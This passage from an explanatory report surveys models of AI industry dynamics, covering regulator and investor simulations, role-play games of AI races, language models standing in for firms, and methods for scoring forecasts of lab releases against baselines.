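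The regulator responds at three levels, set by accident rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. Its tools range from voluntary commitments to sanctions, and it must wait three to ten months before reusing most of them. An audit makes a developer's research 15% less efficient for three months. A sanction also cuts its outside funding by 10%.

Venture capital investors favour developers whose market share is growing, and mark them down for accident risk. They also multiply each developer's score by 1 + 0.5 × *sentiment*, where sentiment is the tone of news coverage on a scale from −1 to 1, so a swing from 0.5 to −0.5 cuts the score by 40%. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that this formula is a guess. They sort the assumptions behind their main result into those they fitted to data, those with some outside support and those they simply chose. The way capital responds to scores and sentiment is in the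 last group. The only assumption they fitted to data is a three-month delay in publishing the scores of private tests.

Dave and colleagues studied whether keeping test questions secret makes scores a better guide to what customers get. With fixed rules, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on nine of 13 tests and widened it on four. They also checked whether the simulation was necessary. A simple formula gives the correct direction of change for all 13 tests when applied to the developers' abilities at the end of the run. It is wrong for three when applied to their abilities at the start, because developers steered their research towards whatever the tests rewarded during the run. The worked model fails this check, since one line of algebra reproduces most of its results.

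The simulation could not produce a glut like the one above. Money turns into research progress after only a short lag, and no developer books computing capacity in advance. The total market grows 3% a month whatever the regulator does, so a penalty can move customers between developers but can't slow demand. Developers also can't enter the market or go bankrupt. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction of any real market. Adding a capacity lag would be a natural next step for studying investment with the simulation.

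### Can limits catch up with capability?

In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026), WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues describe a model they built at AI Safety Camp, a programme for small research teams, to trace how growing AI capability leads to harm, then to public anger, then to regulation that slows capability down. Activists speed up the step from anger to regulation, and industry lobbying obstructs it. The model has no separate rule for investors, who appear only in the loop where each advance in capability encourages the next.

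Its central result comes from a smaller model with two quantities. *C* is capacity, or how far AI has advanced, and *L* is the level that existing limits can contain. The post states the result in words, and two equations reproduce it. If *G* = *C* − *L* is the gap between them, capacity grows at rate *aG* and limits grow at rate *kG*. Subtracting one from the other gives the growth of the gap:

d*G*/d*t* = (*a* − *k*)*G*

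If *k* is smaller than *a*, the gap and capacity both grow exponentially. If *k* equals *a*, the gap stays constant and capacity grows linearly. If *k* is larger than *a*, the gap closes and capacity levels off at *C*₀ + *aG*₀/(*k* − *a*), where *C*₀ and *G*₀ are the starting values.

Suppose that capacity starts at 100, limits start at 50, and *a* is 0.2 a quarter. Capacity levels off at 200 if *k* is 0.3, at 300 if *k* is 0.25, and at 1,100, eleven times its starting level, if *k* is 0.21. The size of *k* − *a* therefore matters to a forecaster as much as its sign.

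The value of *k* depends on every step between an AI incident and a new rule. If there are six steps and each passes on 80% of the signal, only 26% gets through. Officials who would have raised limits at 0.6 times the gap if the full signal had reached them then raise them at 0.16 times, too little to exceed an *a* of 0.2. If the public overreacts at one step and passes on 150%, *k* rises to about 0.29 and capability levels off. WillPetillo and colleagues make this point about amplification and also argue that transparency laws, which look weak, could matter if they shorten the government's response time.

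In the small model, though, limits respond without delay. If they instead stay at 50 for the first five quarters, roughly the wait for a Californian statute, capacity reaches 186 before they begin to move, compared with 139 at the same point with *k* = 0.3 and no delay. A longer delay can change the outcome as well as the timing. If limits respond to the gap as it was ten quarters earlier, *k* has to exceed about 0.27, instead of 0.2, to stop the growth.

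The result also depends on the assumption that limits slow capability growth in proportion to how close they are to capability. If capability grew in proportion to its own size, however strict the limits, no value of *k* would stop it. That could happen if developers moved abroad or if strong models were already free to download. The two equations are based on the assumption that limits work, which is the main question in the debate about pausing AI.

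WillPetillo and colleagues lacked the time and suitable tools to run a *sensitivity analysis*, which checks how much the output changes with the inputs, on the full model. They also revised the model whenever its results looked implausible, so a plausible result can't count as evidence for their assumptions. They value the diagram more than the output because drawing it forced them to make vague beliefs precise. That benefit is a good reason to build such a model, but it doesn't justify citing its forecasts.

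### Investment and cycles

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, ask when investment makes a technology market swing between boom and bust. An *AI winter* is a period when interest and funding collapse, as they did in the 1980s. Their model tracks supply *x*, demand *y* and investment *z*, and a dash marks each one's rate of change:

*x*′ = *bz* − *dx*

*y*′ = *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − α*xy*

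*z*′ = α*xy* − *cz*

Investment creates supply, which decays at rate *d*. Demand recovers at rate *r* towards a ceiling *u*, the size of the market, and falls as supply satisfies it. Investment rises at a rate α with the demand that supply is meeting, and decays at rate *c*.

The behaviour depends on α. Below *cd*/(*bu*), investment is too weak to keep any supply going. Above that level the market settles down, until α passes a critical value:

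α(critical) = [*c*² + 3*cd* + *d*² + √(*c*⁴ + 6*c*³*d* + 11*c*²*d*² + 6*cd*³ + *d*⁴ + 4*cdr*(*c* + *d*))] / (2*bu*)

Above a threshold value of α, supply, demand and investment cycle forever, even though nothing outside the market has changed. With the paper's illustrative values (*b* = 0.025, *c* = *d* = 0.05, *r* = 0.01, *u* = 100), supply survives only if α is above 0.001, and the cycles begin at about 0.005.

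Roman and Bertolotti use the same α for how fast supply satisfies demand and how fast investment responds. The conclusion that investment causes the cycles still holds when each has its own rate, because the critical value then depends on the investment rate and not on the rate at which supply satisfies demand.

The formula also shows that the critical value halves when the market doubles. If investors keep α at 0.003, the market is steady when *u* is 100 but cycles when *u* is 200. This helps to explain what happens in Roman and Bertolotti's larger model, which links ten technologies so that demand for one expands the market for its neighbours. As the markets grow, booms and busts begin at values of α that would not cause them with a single technology. The swings are chaotic, so two runs that start almost identically diverge, and demand eventually collapses.

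Roman and Bertolotti find that these swings are similar in shape to trading in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that boomed in 2021. They did not fit the parameters to that market or to AI, and they don't say how long a unit of time is. At the critical value, the equations imply a cycle of about 450 units, which is 15 months if a unit is a day and 37 years if it is a month. The demand equation also fits AI poorly, because it assumes that supply uses up demand, while customers who get more AI have so far wanted more of it.

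The model has no regulator, and Roman and Bertolotti mention regulation mainly as a shock that could set off a collapse. A modeller could add a regulator whose rules change either *r*, the speed at which demand recovers, or the size of the market. Halving *r* would lower the critical value of α by less than 1%, while cutting the market from 200 to 100 would double that value and stop the cycles for investors with α = 0.003. In the worked model, by contrast, the regulator's restriction caused the glut, because the developer had booked its capacity a year earlier.

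## Finding the numbers: experiments, role-play games and simulated actors

The worked model of developers, investors and regulators used only invented numbers, such as the 10% growth that alarms its regulator. Forecasting with a model like it requires real numbers, and each kind of source is good for different ones.

| Source | What it can supply | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | Lags, thresholds, and what each actor looks at | People may not follow the rule they describe |
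| Records of past decisions | How strongly and how quickly actors have responded | Few cases, and other news on the same dates |
| Laboratory experiments | Whether one signal changes people's choices | Volunteers are not companies |
| Role-play games | Moves and sequences the modeller had not considered | How often they would happen |
| Language models playing the actors | Many cheap runs of a scenario | Human numbers, unless someone has checked them against people |

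### Interviews, documents and release dates

Interviews can show how an organisation actually makes decisions. Morecroft (1983), in *Rationality and Structure in Behavioral Models of Business Systems*, modelled the sales force of a company that sold advanced office equipment, taking the rules mostly from interviews and group discussions. Each sales manager promised senior executives a certain volume of sales. Staff widely agreed that this figure depended heavily on recent sales, though in principle it could have come from a market forecast. Morecroft therefore set it to a moving average of past sales, with a twelve-month time constant. Managers then added a 5% safety margin before passing the target to their salespeople.

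Documents are most useful for estimating lags. A modeller can directly use Anthropic's habit of booking computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, or the start date of a Californian law. Documents are less reliable for predicting what an organisation will do under pressure, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge to pause.

To measure how strongly an actor responds, a modeller needs a record of its decisions. For example, a modeller can use release dates to estimate how a rival's release affects a lab's own timing. Longer gaps between a lab's releases are more likely to contain a rival's release, so simply comparing gaps with and without one would make rivals appear to slow the lab down even if they had no effect.

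Counting weeks avoids the problem. Suppose a lab made 13 major releases over 104 weeks, and 34 of those weeks came just after a rival's major release. If the lab released 7 models in those 34 weeks and 6 in the other 70, its weekly release rate was 7/34 = 0.206 after a rival's release and 6/70 = 0.086 otherwise, a ratio of 2.4. A simulation could multiply the lab's usual chance of releasing by 2.4 in the week after a rival's release.

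The estimate is very uncertain. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √(1/7 + 1/6) = 0.56, so the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 7.1, which includes 1, the value at which rivals make no difference. Pooling four labs with identical records would narrow the interval to between 1.4 and 4.1. That would be too narrow, because the labs' releases aren't independent: each lab's release is also an event that the others respond to. Including earlier years would add releases, but labs may have worked at a different pace then.

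Experiments can hold other news constant, which records like this can't, but their participants aren't making the real decisions. The race game with 338 volunteers is therefore better evidence for the form of a rule describing how labs behave than for the size of the effect.

### Intelligence Rising

In a role-play game, people take the parts of the actors and can make moves that nobody wrote down in advance. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. Groups from AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities, among others, arranged 38 of the games. The other five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be well informed about AI risk. At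 least 39 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

The usual game has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to its moves without seeing the others'. A team can take up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and decides how to divide its research effort. It can keep either secret. A facilitator works out what happens, using dice and each team's scores for budget and for soft, military and cyber power. Research moves the teams towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

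Several patterns recurred:

- When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They urged governments to take safety seriously but left their own safety work until late.
- Governments mostly reacted to problems that AI had already caused. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying.
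- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly. When the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, usually at least one defected.
- No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that games often ended better when players paused development earlier. Together with the last pattern, this suggests a rule in which a lab becomes less willing to pause as it nears the finish. Models of racing labs that use one fixed level of safety or speed can't include such a rule, so a modeller who had read only those might not have thought to test it.

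The evidence for how often these things happen is much weaker, because it comes from the memories of three facilitators, who all helped design the game and write the paper. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, each listed the recurring patterns separately, using their own old forms as a reminder, and then they combined the lists. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their memories don't count as independent observations even when they match.

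Some of the patterns also come from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the slowness of governments is partly an assumption of the game. The facilitator decides whether an attack or a nationalisation succeeds. Players, mostly from Europe and North America, were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, so the finding that China behaved more predictably than the United States may only reflect how Westerners imagine China.

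Even a perfect record of the games would leave the rate of delay uncertain. If teams had faced the choice to delay in all 43 games and never taken it, the true rate among similar players could still be as high as 7%. Real executives, who have real companies to lose, might delay more or less often. To estimate frequencies, a modeller would need to have an outside observer log every move during play and to run the same scenario many times with one condition changed.

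### Language models as firms

Running 43 games took four years, while a computer can simulate thousands of decisions in a day. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a small open language model, Qwen3-8B, to play 300 firms deciding whether to use AI and whether to insure against the losses it might cause. The model also does the bargaining. Four vendors sell AI services and four private insurers sell cover, with a fifth insurer as a backstop. The simulation covers 300 days in 100 rounds.

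Each firm's choice goes through three stages:

1. **Attention.** The firm sees three of the four vendors. The program picks one at random and the others with weights based on marketing, reputation and how well the vendor suits the firm's industry. By the paper's formula, a financial firm fails to see the vendor aimed at its industry about 9% of the time, and fails to see one aimed at manufacturers and utilities about 39% of the time.
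2. **Assessment.** The program gives the language model a description of the firm, including its cash, appetite for risk, past losses, level of panic and how many of its neighbours use AI. The model returns a yes or no, a score between 0 and 1, and a reason.
3. **Decision.** The program accepts a yes only if the score clears a threshold. The firm then negotiates a price and contract length. A firm using AI makes a similar choice about insurance, but formulas set the premiums, so the model can't invent a cheap policy.

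The threshold in the last stage strongly affects the results. For a firm with middling traits and no neighbours using AI, the formula requires a score of about 0.96 in the first round. By the final round, if three-quarters of its neighbours use AI and it has had no losses, about 0.60 is enough. A firm that scored AI at 0.8 throughout would therefore reject it at first and adopt it later. Yuan and colleagues treat the S-shaped rise in adoption, which is typical of new technologies, as evidence that the simulation is realistic, but the falling threshold produces part of that shape. The program also gives the language model the threshold, so the score isn't an independent judgement.

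When insurance was available, 84% of firms were using AI at the end, compared with 75% when it was not, and an average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt instead of 4.3. Yuan and colleagues then reran the insured market with explicit rules in place of the language model. Under the rules, 76% of firms adopted AI and an average of 4.7 went bankrupt. Only 41% had insurance, compared with 82% when the language model made the decisions. Replacing the language model with rules therefore increased bankruptcies about as much as removing insurance did.

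Neither take-up figure comes from real firms. Yuan and colleagues use outside statistics to set expectations about which kinds of firm buy more, but not about how many buy. The losses have a firmer basis, because AI agents carried out 68,058 office tasks and a program recorded their mistakes. But the simulation multiplies those losses by a chosen factor of 3.35 before adding them to a firm's accounts.

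### Do language models choose as people do?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that language models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each lab does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. This is a coordination problem, so language models would be a poor way to predict which of the two outcomes real labs would reach.

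*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared models with published human data on a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Each token put into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People typically contribute about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds. Teo ran versions of Qwen 2.5 ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and at every size contributions stayed flat or rose. The models cooperated more when the instructions described a game with no fixed end, but they kept contributing in a known final round.

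Teo concludes that these models recognise the type of game and keep to one level of play, without revising their beliefs about the other players. If a modeller used them to simulate four labs sharing the cost of safety research, the simulated labs would probably keep contributing, whereas contributions among people would decline over time.

Other models behave differently. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso that tested 25 models on 38 games. The most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least, and models did defect in the last round. The choice of language model is therefore an influential input to the simulation.

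More capable models tend to be more strategic than people. In another game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 picks 33, one who expects others to pick 33 picks 22, and one more step of reasoning gives 15. People's first guesses cluster around 37. In a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues that Teo cites, frontier models guessed about 18, a step or two further along. Teo also found that raising a model's randomness setting spreads out its answers but doesn't reproduce the mix of shallow and deep reasoners that spreads out human answers.

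*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for rock-paper-scissors. The study compared records of 411 people, who each played 300 rounds against a computer program with an exploitable pattern, with the play of four language models under matching conditions. The strongest models won more often than people did. The researchers then used an AI system to search for short programs that predicted each player's next move. The best program for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent in more detail than the best program for people, and also learned from what would have happened if it had moved differently.

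These studies compare language models with individual volunteers. A model that reasons further ahead than a volunteer might be closer to a company, but no result here shows that it is. A modeller can at least have the language model play a game with known human results first, then run the simulation again with actors that follow fixed rules instead. Dave and colleagues use both kinds of run in their simulation of the AI industry. They take their statistics from the fixed-rule runs, and use the smaller number of language-model runs mainly to read the actors' reasons and check whether the results point the same way.

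### Morecroft's two checks

A modeller can check a rule from any of these sources before combining it with other rules. Morecroft's 1985 article *Rationality in the Analysis of Behavioral Simulation Models* proposes two ways to do this, *premise description* and *partial model testing*.

Premise description means writing down, for each rule, what the actor knows, what the actor leaves out, and which habit, incentive or division of labour explains the omission. In the sales company, managers knew past sales but took no account of morale. Salespeople knew their target and made no attempt to maximise the company's revenue. Applied to the worked model of the AI industry, the check exposes the gap that caused its glut:

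| Rule | What the actor uses | What the actor leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer books capacity | Latest demand and its growth | The regulator's rising pressure |
| Regulator restricts deployment | Growth in demand | Capacity the developer has already booked |
| Investors set a funding limit | Latest demand and its growth | The regulator's rising pressure |

Partial model testing means running one or a few rules while holding everything else constant. Morecroft assumes that people act sensibly given what they know, so each rule should look sensible by itself. If a rule looks foolish, the modeller has probably misunderstood it. In the sales example, 400 people each work a standard 130 hours a month, plus about 10% overtime, and need 60 hours to make a sale. The market then becomes harder, and the time needed rises to 90 hours.

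- **Overtime alone.** With the target and morale held fixed, sales fall by a third, and salespeople respond by raising overtime from 10% to nearly 40%, mostly within two months.
- **Target alone.** With overtime and morale held fixed, managers lower the target gradually. After twelve months it has absorbed more than 60% of the fall in sales.
- **Everything together.** Overtime props up sales at first, which hides part of the change in the market from the managers, so they lower the target more slowly. Long hours and missed targets damage morale. By month 10 the salespeople are achieving less than a motivated team would with no overtime. Managers can't tell this decline from a weaker market, and they keep the pressure on. Sales fall until month 20.

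When a sale takes just 20% longer, the same rules work well. The trap appears only after a shock large enough to damage morale, so a modeller who tested only small changes would miss it.

The worked model passes the same test. If demand keeps growing at 20% a quarter, a developer following its rule books exactly the capacity it will need. The 71% excess appears only when the regulator's rule is added. Sterman's beer-game players would also pass, because if beer arrived at once they would have no outstanding orders to ignore. Passing shows only that a rule is plausible. A lab might follow a different, equally sensible rule, and finding out which one it follows requires evidence about the lab.

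### Varying all the numbers

Once the rules are in place, a sensitivity analysis that varies all the inputs at once, as Saltelli and colleagues recommend, shows which numbers deserve more research. A modeller can do it in six steps:

1. List every number in the model, and every choice of structure, such as who moves first.
2. Give each number a low and a high value, with a wider range where the source is weaker.
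3. Run every combination, or a few thousand random ones if there are too many.
4. For each input, compare the average result at its high value with the average at its low value.
5. Check for interactions between inputs.
6. Spend research time on the inputs that have both a wide range and a large effect.

Here are all eight combinations of three inputs to the worked model, using invented ranges and assuming that investors fund every booking. The last two columns give the peak excess capacity for each of the two booking lags.

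| Growth before the restriction | Growth after it | Four-quarter lag | Six-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| 15% | 2% | 62% | 105% |
| 25% | 10% | 67% | 115% |
| 25% | 2% | 126% | 239% |

On average, raising growth before the restriction from its low to its high value adds 82 percentage points to the excess. Cutting growth after the restriction from 10% to 2% adds 75, and the longer lag adds 54. The effect of the lag depends heavily on the other two inputs, ranging from 11 points in the mildest case to 113 in the most severe.

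Yuan and colleagues tested their insurance simulation more narrowly. They changed one setting at a time, moving the economic settings mostly by about 10% in either direction, and used a single random seed. Insurance raised adoption in all 14 runs, by 3.9 to 12.6 points, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the exact values. But replacing the language model with rules halved insurance take-up, so a sensitivity analysis that varies only the numbers can miss the assumption that matters most.

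### Counting parameters against data

A *free parameter* is a number the modeller could have adjusted after seeing the data. With enough of them, a model can fit any history and still forecast badly. Yuan and colleagues chose more than twenty numbers just to set their threshold for adopting AI. A rule for a regulator's behaviour with a trigger, a threshold, a rate of leakage and a lag has four free parameters, more than the three American state laws on frontier AI that a modeller might fit it to.

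There are also fewer independent observations than there appear to be. Daily share prices for the month around one model release describe a single event, so they count as one observation when estimating how investors respond to releases. A common rule of thumb in regression is to have about ten observations for each fitted parameter. By that standard, the invented record of 13 releases is enough to fit one parameter.

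Wang and colleagues reduce overfitting by scoring each candidate program on its simplicity and on how well it predicts data it wasn't fitted to. This method needs tens of thousands of observed choices. Nobody has that many for AI labs, so a modeller has to cut the number of free parameters instead.

The worked model has ten inputs. The starting level of demand only sets the scale. Company filings can supply the booking lag, the growth of demand so far and the delay in reporting it. That leaves six:

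- the regulator's growth trigger and pressure threshold;
- growth under the restriction;
- the investors' two funding limits and the growth rate at which they switch between them.

A modeller who only wants to forecast the peak excess can drop the switching rate, the lower funding limit, which never takes effect, and the regulator's trigger and threshold, which don't affect the peak. That leaves two free numbers, the upper funding limit and growth under the restriction. The closest evidence for growth under a restriction is the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. Those two episodes are enough to suggest a range for the number but too few to fit it.

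## Scoring a behavioural forecast against its rivals

Once a modeller has chosen a behavioural model's rules and numbers, they can compare its forecasts with those from the rational-actor benchmark and from a simple count of past cases. A fair comparison requires an *out-of-sample test*, which checks the forecasts against events that nobody used to build or fit the models.

### Setting up the comparison

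A fair comparison has five steps:

1. Write a question with a closing date and an answer that outsiders can check.
2. Record each model's probability before anyone knows the answer.
3. Include a naive baseline, such as how often the event has happened before.
4. Score every forecast on every question.
5. Report how far luck alone could have moved the scores.

The first step is hard because even "release" is ambiguous. Accrue's *What day will OpenAI next release a new frontier model?* gives the rules of one betting market. The public must be able to use the model, so an open waiting list counts but a closed test does not. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which would not have counted as a release under that rule. Anyone asking how rivals react to releases has to decide beforehand whether such a launch counts.

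For the second step, *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) has each forecaster publish a hash of their probabilities, which is a code computed from them that doesn't reveal them. After the deadline, the forecaster publishes the probabilities, and anyone can check that they match the hash.

Past events supply test cases immediately. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) poses questions as of a past date and gives AI forecasters only the information that was public by then. This restriction is harder to apply to a hand-built model, because a modeller who remembers that Claude Opus 5 followed Kimi K3 within days can't forget it while choosing a release rule.

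### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

In an invented example, a rival releases a flagship model within two weeks of another lab's in 7 cases out of 10. The behavioural model forecasts a 70% chance each time. The baseline forecast is 60%, the frequency in earlier cases. The rational-actor forecast is 50%, because the game has two equilibria and the modeller gives them equal weight.

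| Forecast | Score if the rival releases | Score if it doesn't | Average over the 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural model, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Past frequency, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Game with two equilibria, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term does not depend on the forecast. The second is smallest when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they actually believe. If a game has only one equilibrium, the modeller should allow for the chance that the game is wrong before forecasting from it, because entering its prediction as a certainty would score badly. On these ten cases, "the rival always responds" scores 0.30 and "the rival never responds" scores 0.70.

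The baseline matters because most of the events people ask about don't happen. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) found in *Whether Is Not When* that 74% of the yes/no questions on Polymarket, a betting site, had resolved No. Someone who always answered No would have been right about three times out of four without knowing anything about the events.

The frequency should also come from earlier cases. If it were computed from the same ten releases, it would be 70%, and forecasting 70% every time would tie with the behavioural model. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) deliberately used this hindsight frequency as its baseline, which no other constant forecast can beat. Four Claude models that saw only the text of each question beat the baseline by 0.024 to 0.033, on more than 1,100 questions each. Qwen 7B, a small open model, did worse than the baseline.

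A market price is a tougher baseline, but it may reflect inside information. In December 2025, four Polymarket accounts together made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th, as Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th. If insiders set the price, a behavioural model can score worse than the market even if the model's rules are sound.

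### Why ten releases are not enough

In the example, the behavioural model beats the baseline by 0.01 on average. It gains 0.07 on the baseline each time the rival releases and loses 0.13 each time the rival doesn't. These gains and losses have a standard deviation of about 0.092, so the standard error of the average gap over *n* independent events is 0.092/√*n*. For a gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, *n* must be (2 × 0.092/0.01)², or about 340.

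With ten events, the standard error of the gap is 0.029, almost three times the gap itself. If the rival had responded six times instead of seven, the baseline would have had the better score, 0.24 against 0.25. Even if the true probability of a response is exactly 70%, the baseline will score better in 35% of ten-event samples.

With a sample of 340, a true gap of 0.01 will look smaller than two standard errors half the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give a formula for the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap with a one-sided 5% test. It gives about 520 events for this example, and about 1,400 under their own assumptions, in which the two forecasts typically differ by 15 points.

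Andrews and Farboodi's list of major releases has only 30 dates in a little over three years. At that rate, reaching 340 dates would take about 35 years. Labs now release models more often, but a lab's rules are unlikely to stay the same for even a decade.

In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the mathematician Niall MacKay (2025) describes winning a department's tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay won by 0.002 over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner needs a lead of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so the win was probably luck.

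Models are easier to separate when their forecasts differ more. The behavioural model leads the 50% forecast by 0.04, and about 84 events would be enough to establish that lead. Varying a model's forecasts with the circumstances can also make its lead easier to establish. Suppose the model gives 90% when a release threatens one of the rival's products and 50% otherwise, that the two situations are equally common, and that both probabilities are correct. The average forecast is still 70%, but the expected score falls to 0.17 and the lead over the baseline rises to 0.05. About 37 events are then enough, which the labs might produce in four years. A modeller who expects to be tested should therefore make the forecast depend on the signals in the rule.

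### Getting more from a short record

Forecasters can collect evidence faster by asking many smaller questions, such as whether a given lab will cut its prices or publish a safety report this month. But the answers often share a cause. Fan and colleagues studied 1,551 contracts on conflicts between countries, which covered 338 questions with different deadlines and 45 separate conflicts. To measure uncertainty, they resampled whole conflicts instead of single contracts. If 340 questions about AI labs came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would provide about as much evidence as 113 independent questions.

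Even a large, careful tournament can end without a clear winner. In Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answered the same 99 questions in early 2026. The professionals led by 1.25 points a question on Metaculus's scale, but a lead that large would occur by luck about a quarter of the time. If the gap and the spread stayed the same, the lead would take roughly 840 questions to reach two standard errors.

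Small questions can also be too easy. Fan and colleagues found that, one day before the news, Polymarket prices were on the right side of 50% for all 51 central-bank decisions they checked, but for only 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events. Forecasters should likewise score predictions about scheduled regulatory decisions, such as a governor's signing deadline, separately from predictions about unscheduled ones, such as a sudden restriction on a model.

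Another way is to score a whole range of dates. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, traders put the chance of a strike by that date at 20% and by the end of the year at 75%. So they thought that if a strike came that year, there was about a 27% chance it would come by 28 February. Fan and colleagues use the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, because it splits exactly into a score for whether the event happens and a score for when. In base 2, the log of 0.20 is −2.3, of which −0.4 comes from the 75% (whether) and −1.9 from the 27% (when), so the traders lost most of their score on timing.

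Across all the questions, only about an eighth of the information in market prices concerned timing. If markets on AI labs are similar, a behavioural model with a measured reaction delay might add the most on timing. It would forecast the probability of a reaction in each fortnight after a release, so each release would test the delay as well as the decision.

A forecaster can also publish a full path and compare it with events. The AI Futures Project did this with its scenario AI 2027, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. A path produces many numbers to check, but they depend on each other, so the choice of weights changes the result.

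The last way is to test each rule separately. Comparing a 70% forecast with a 60% one tests whether the true rate is above 65%, the midpoint. Showing that a true rate of 70% differs from the old 60% takes only about 84 events, a quarter as many as that comparison needs. The finding is weaker, though, because it would show that rivals have changed their behaviour but not that the new forecast is better. Rules that pass separately can also fail when combined, as those of Morecroft's sales managers and salespeople did.

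### The Oracle's Gambit

Checking a model against one famous decision is much easier than any of this. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond, to model the release of an AI system that helps both to repair software and to attack it. The lab chooses how many weeks defenders get the new model before attackers can use it, and zero weeks means a public release.

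Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit. Each step's chance of success in a given week depends on the AI model used. When both sides use Mythos Preview, the paper's probabilities imply that attackers need 7.1 weeks on average to build an exploit and defenders need 10.2 weeks to ship a patch. If attackers have only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, they need 11.7 weeks, and defenders usually ship first.

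The lab weighs this protection against a cost for each week of delay. For Mythos Preview, the best choice is a 24-week head start, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic did give selected partners early access through Project Glasswing, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

The agreement is weak evidence that the game can forecast labs' decisions. Landolt and colleagues knew about Glasswing when they wrote the paper, so they could not have forecast it. They also solved the game for three earlier steps, from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o4-mini, then to Claude Opus 4.5, then to Opus 4.6. A head start was the best choice in 80% to 87% of simulation runs for those steps, and in 95% for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI and Anthropic put the three earlier models straight on general release. If the four percentages are treated as forecasts of what labs would do, their average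 Brier score is 0.53, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

That reading is unfair because the paper is about what a lab should do. But if the three public releases aren't evidence against the game, Glasswing isn't evidence for it.

The length of the head start would be a sharper test, but the game doesn't pin it down. With one software flaw instead of two, the best window falls from 24 weeks to 12. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value from a range they had tried. The probabilities of success come from five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1. About two months after the restricted launch, on 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Someone could now pick a delay cost that makes the game predict two months, so a match would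 not be evidence for the game.

Other explanations also predict a restricted release. A lab might hold back any model whose hacking ability jumps, without calculating a window, or might limit access because it is short of computing capacity, as Anthropic was that spring. To distinguish between these explanations, Landolt and colleagues could choose values for the number of flaws and the delay cost now, then publish a predicted window for the next model before its developer announces anything.

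### Forecasts that have resolved

A few forecasts about AI labs and governments were registered in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the most useful ones, from a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Four of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models.

| Risk area | Change | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
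|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | – |

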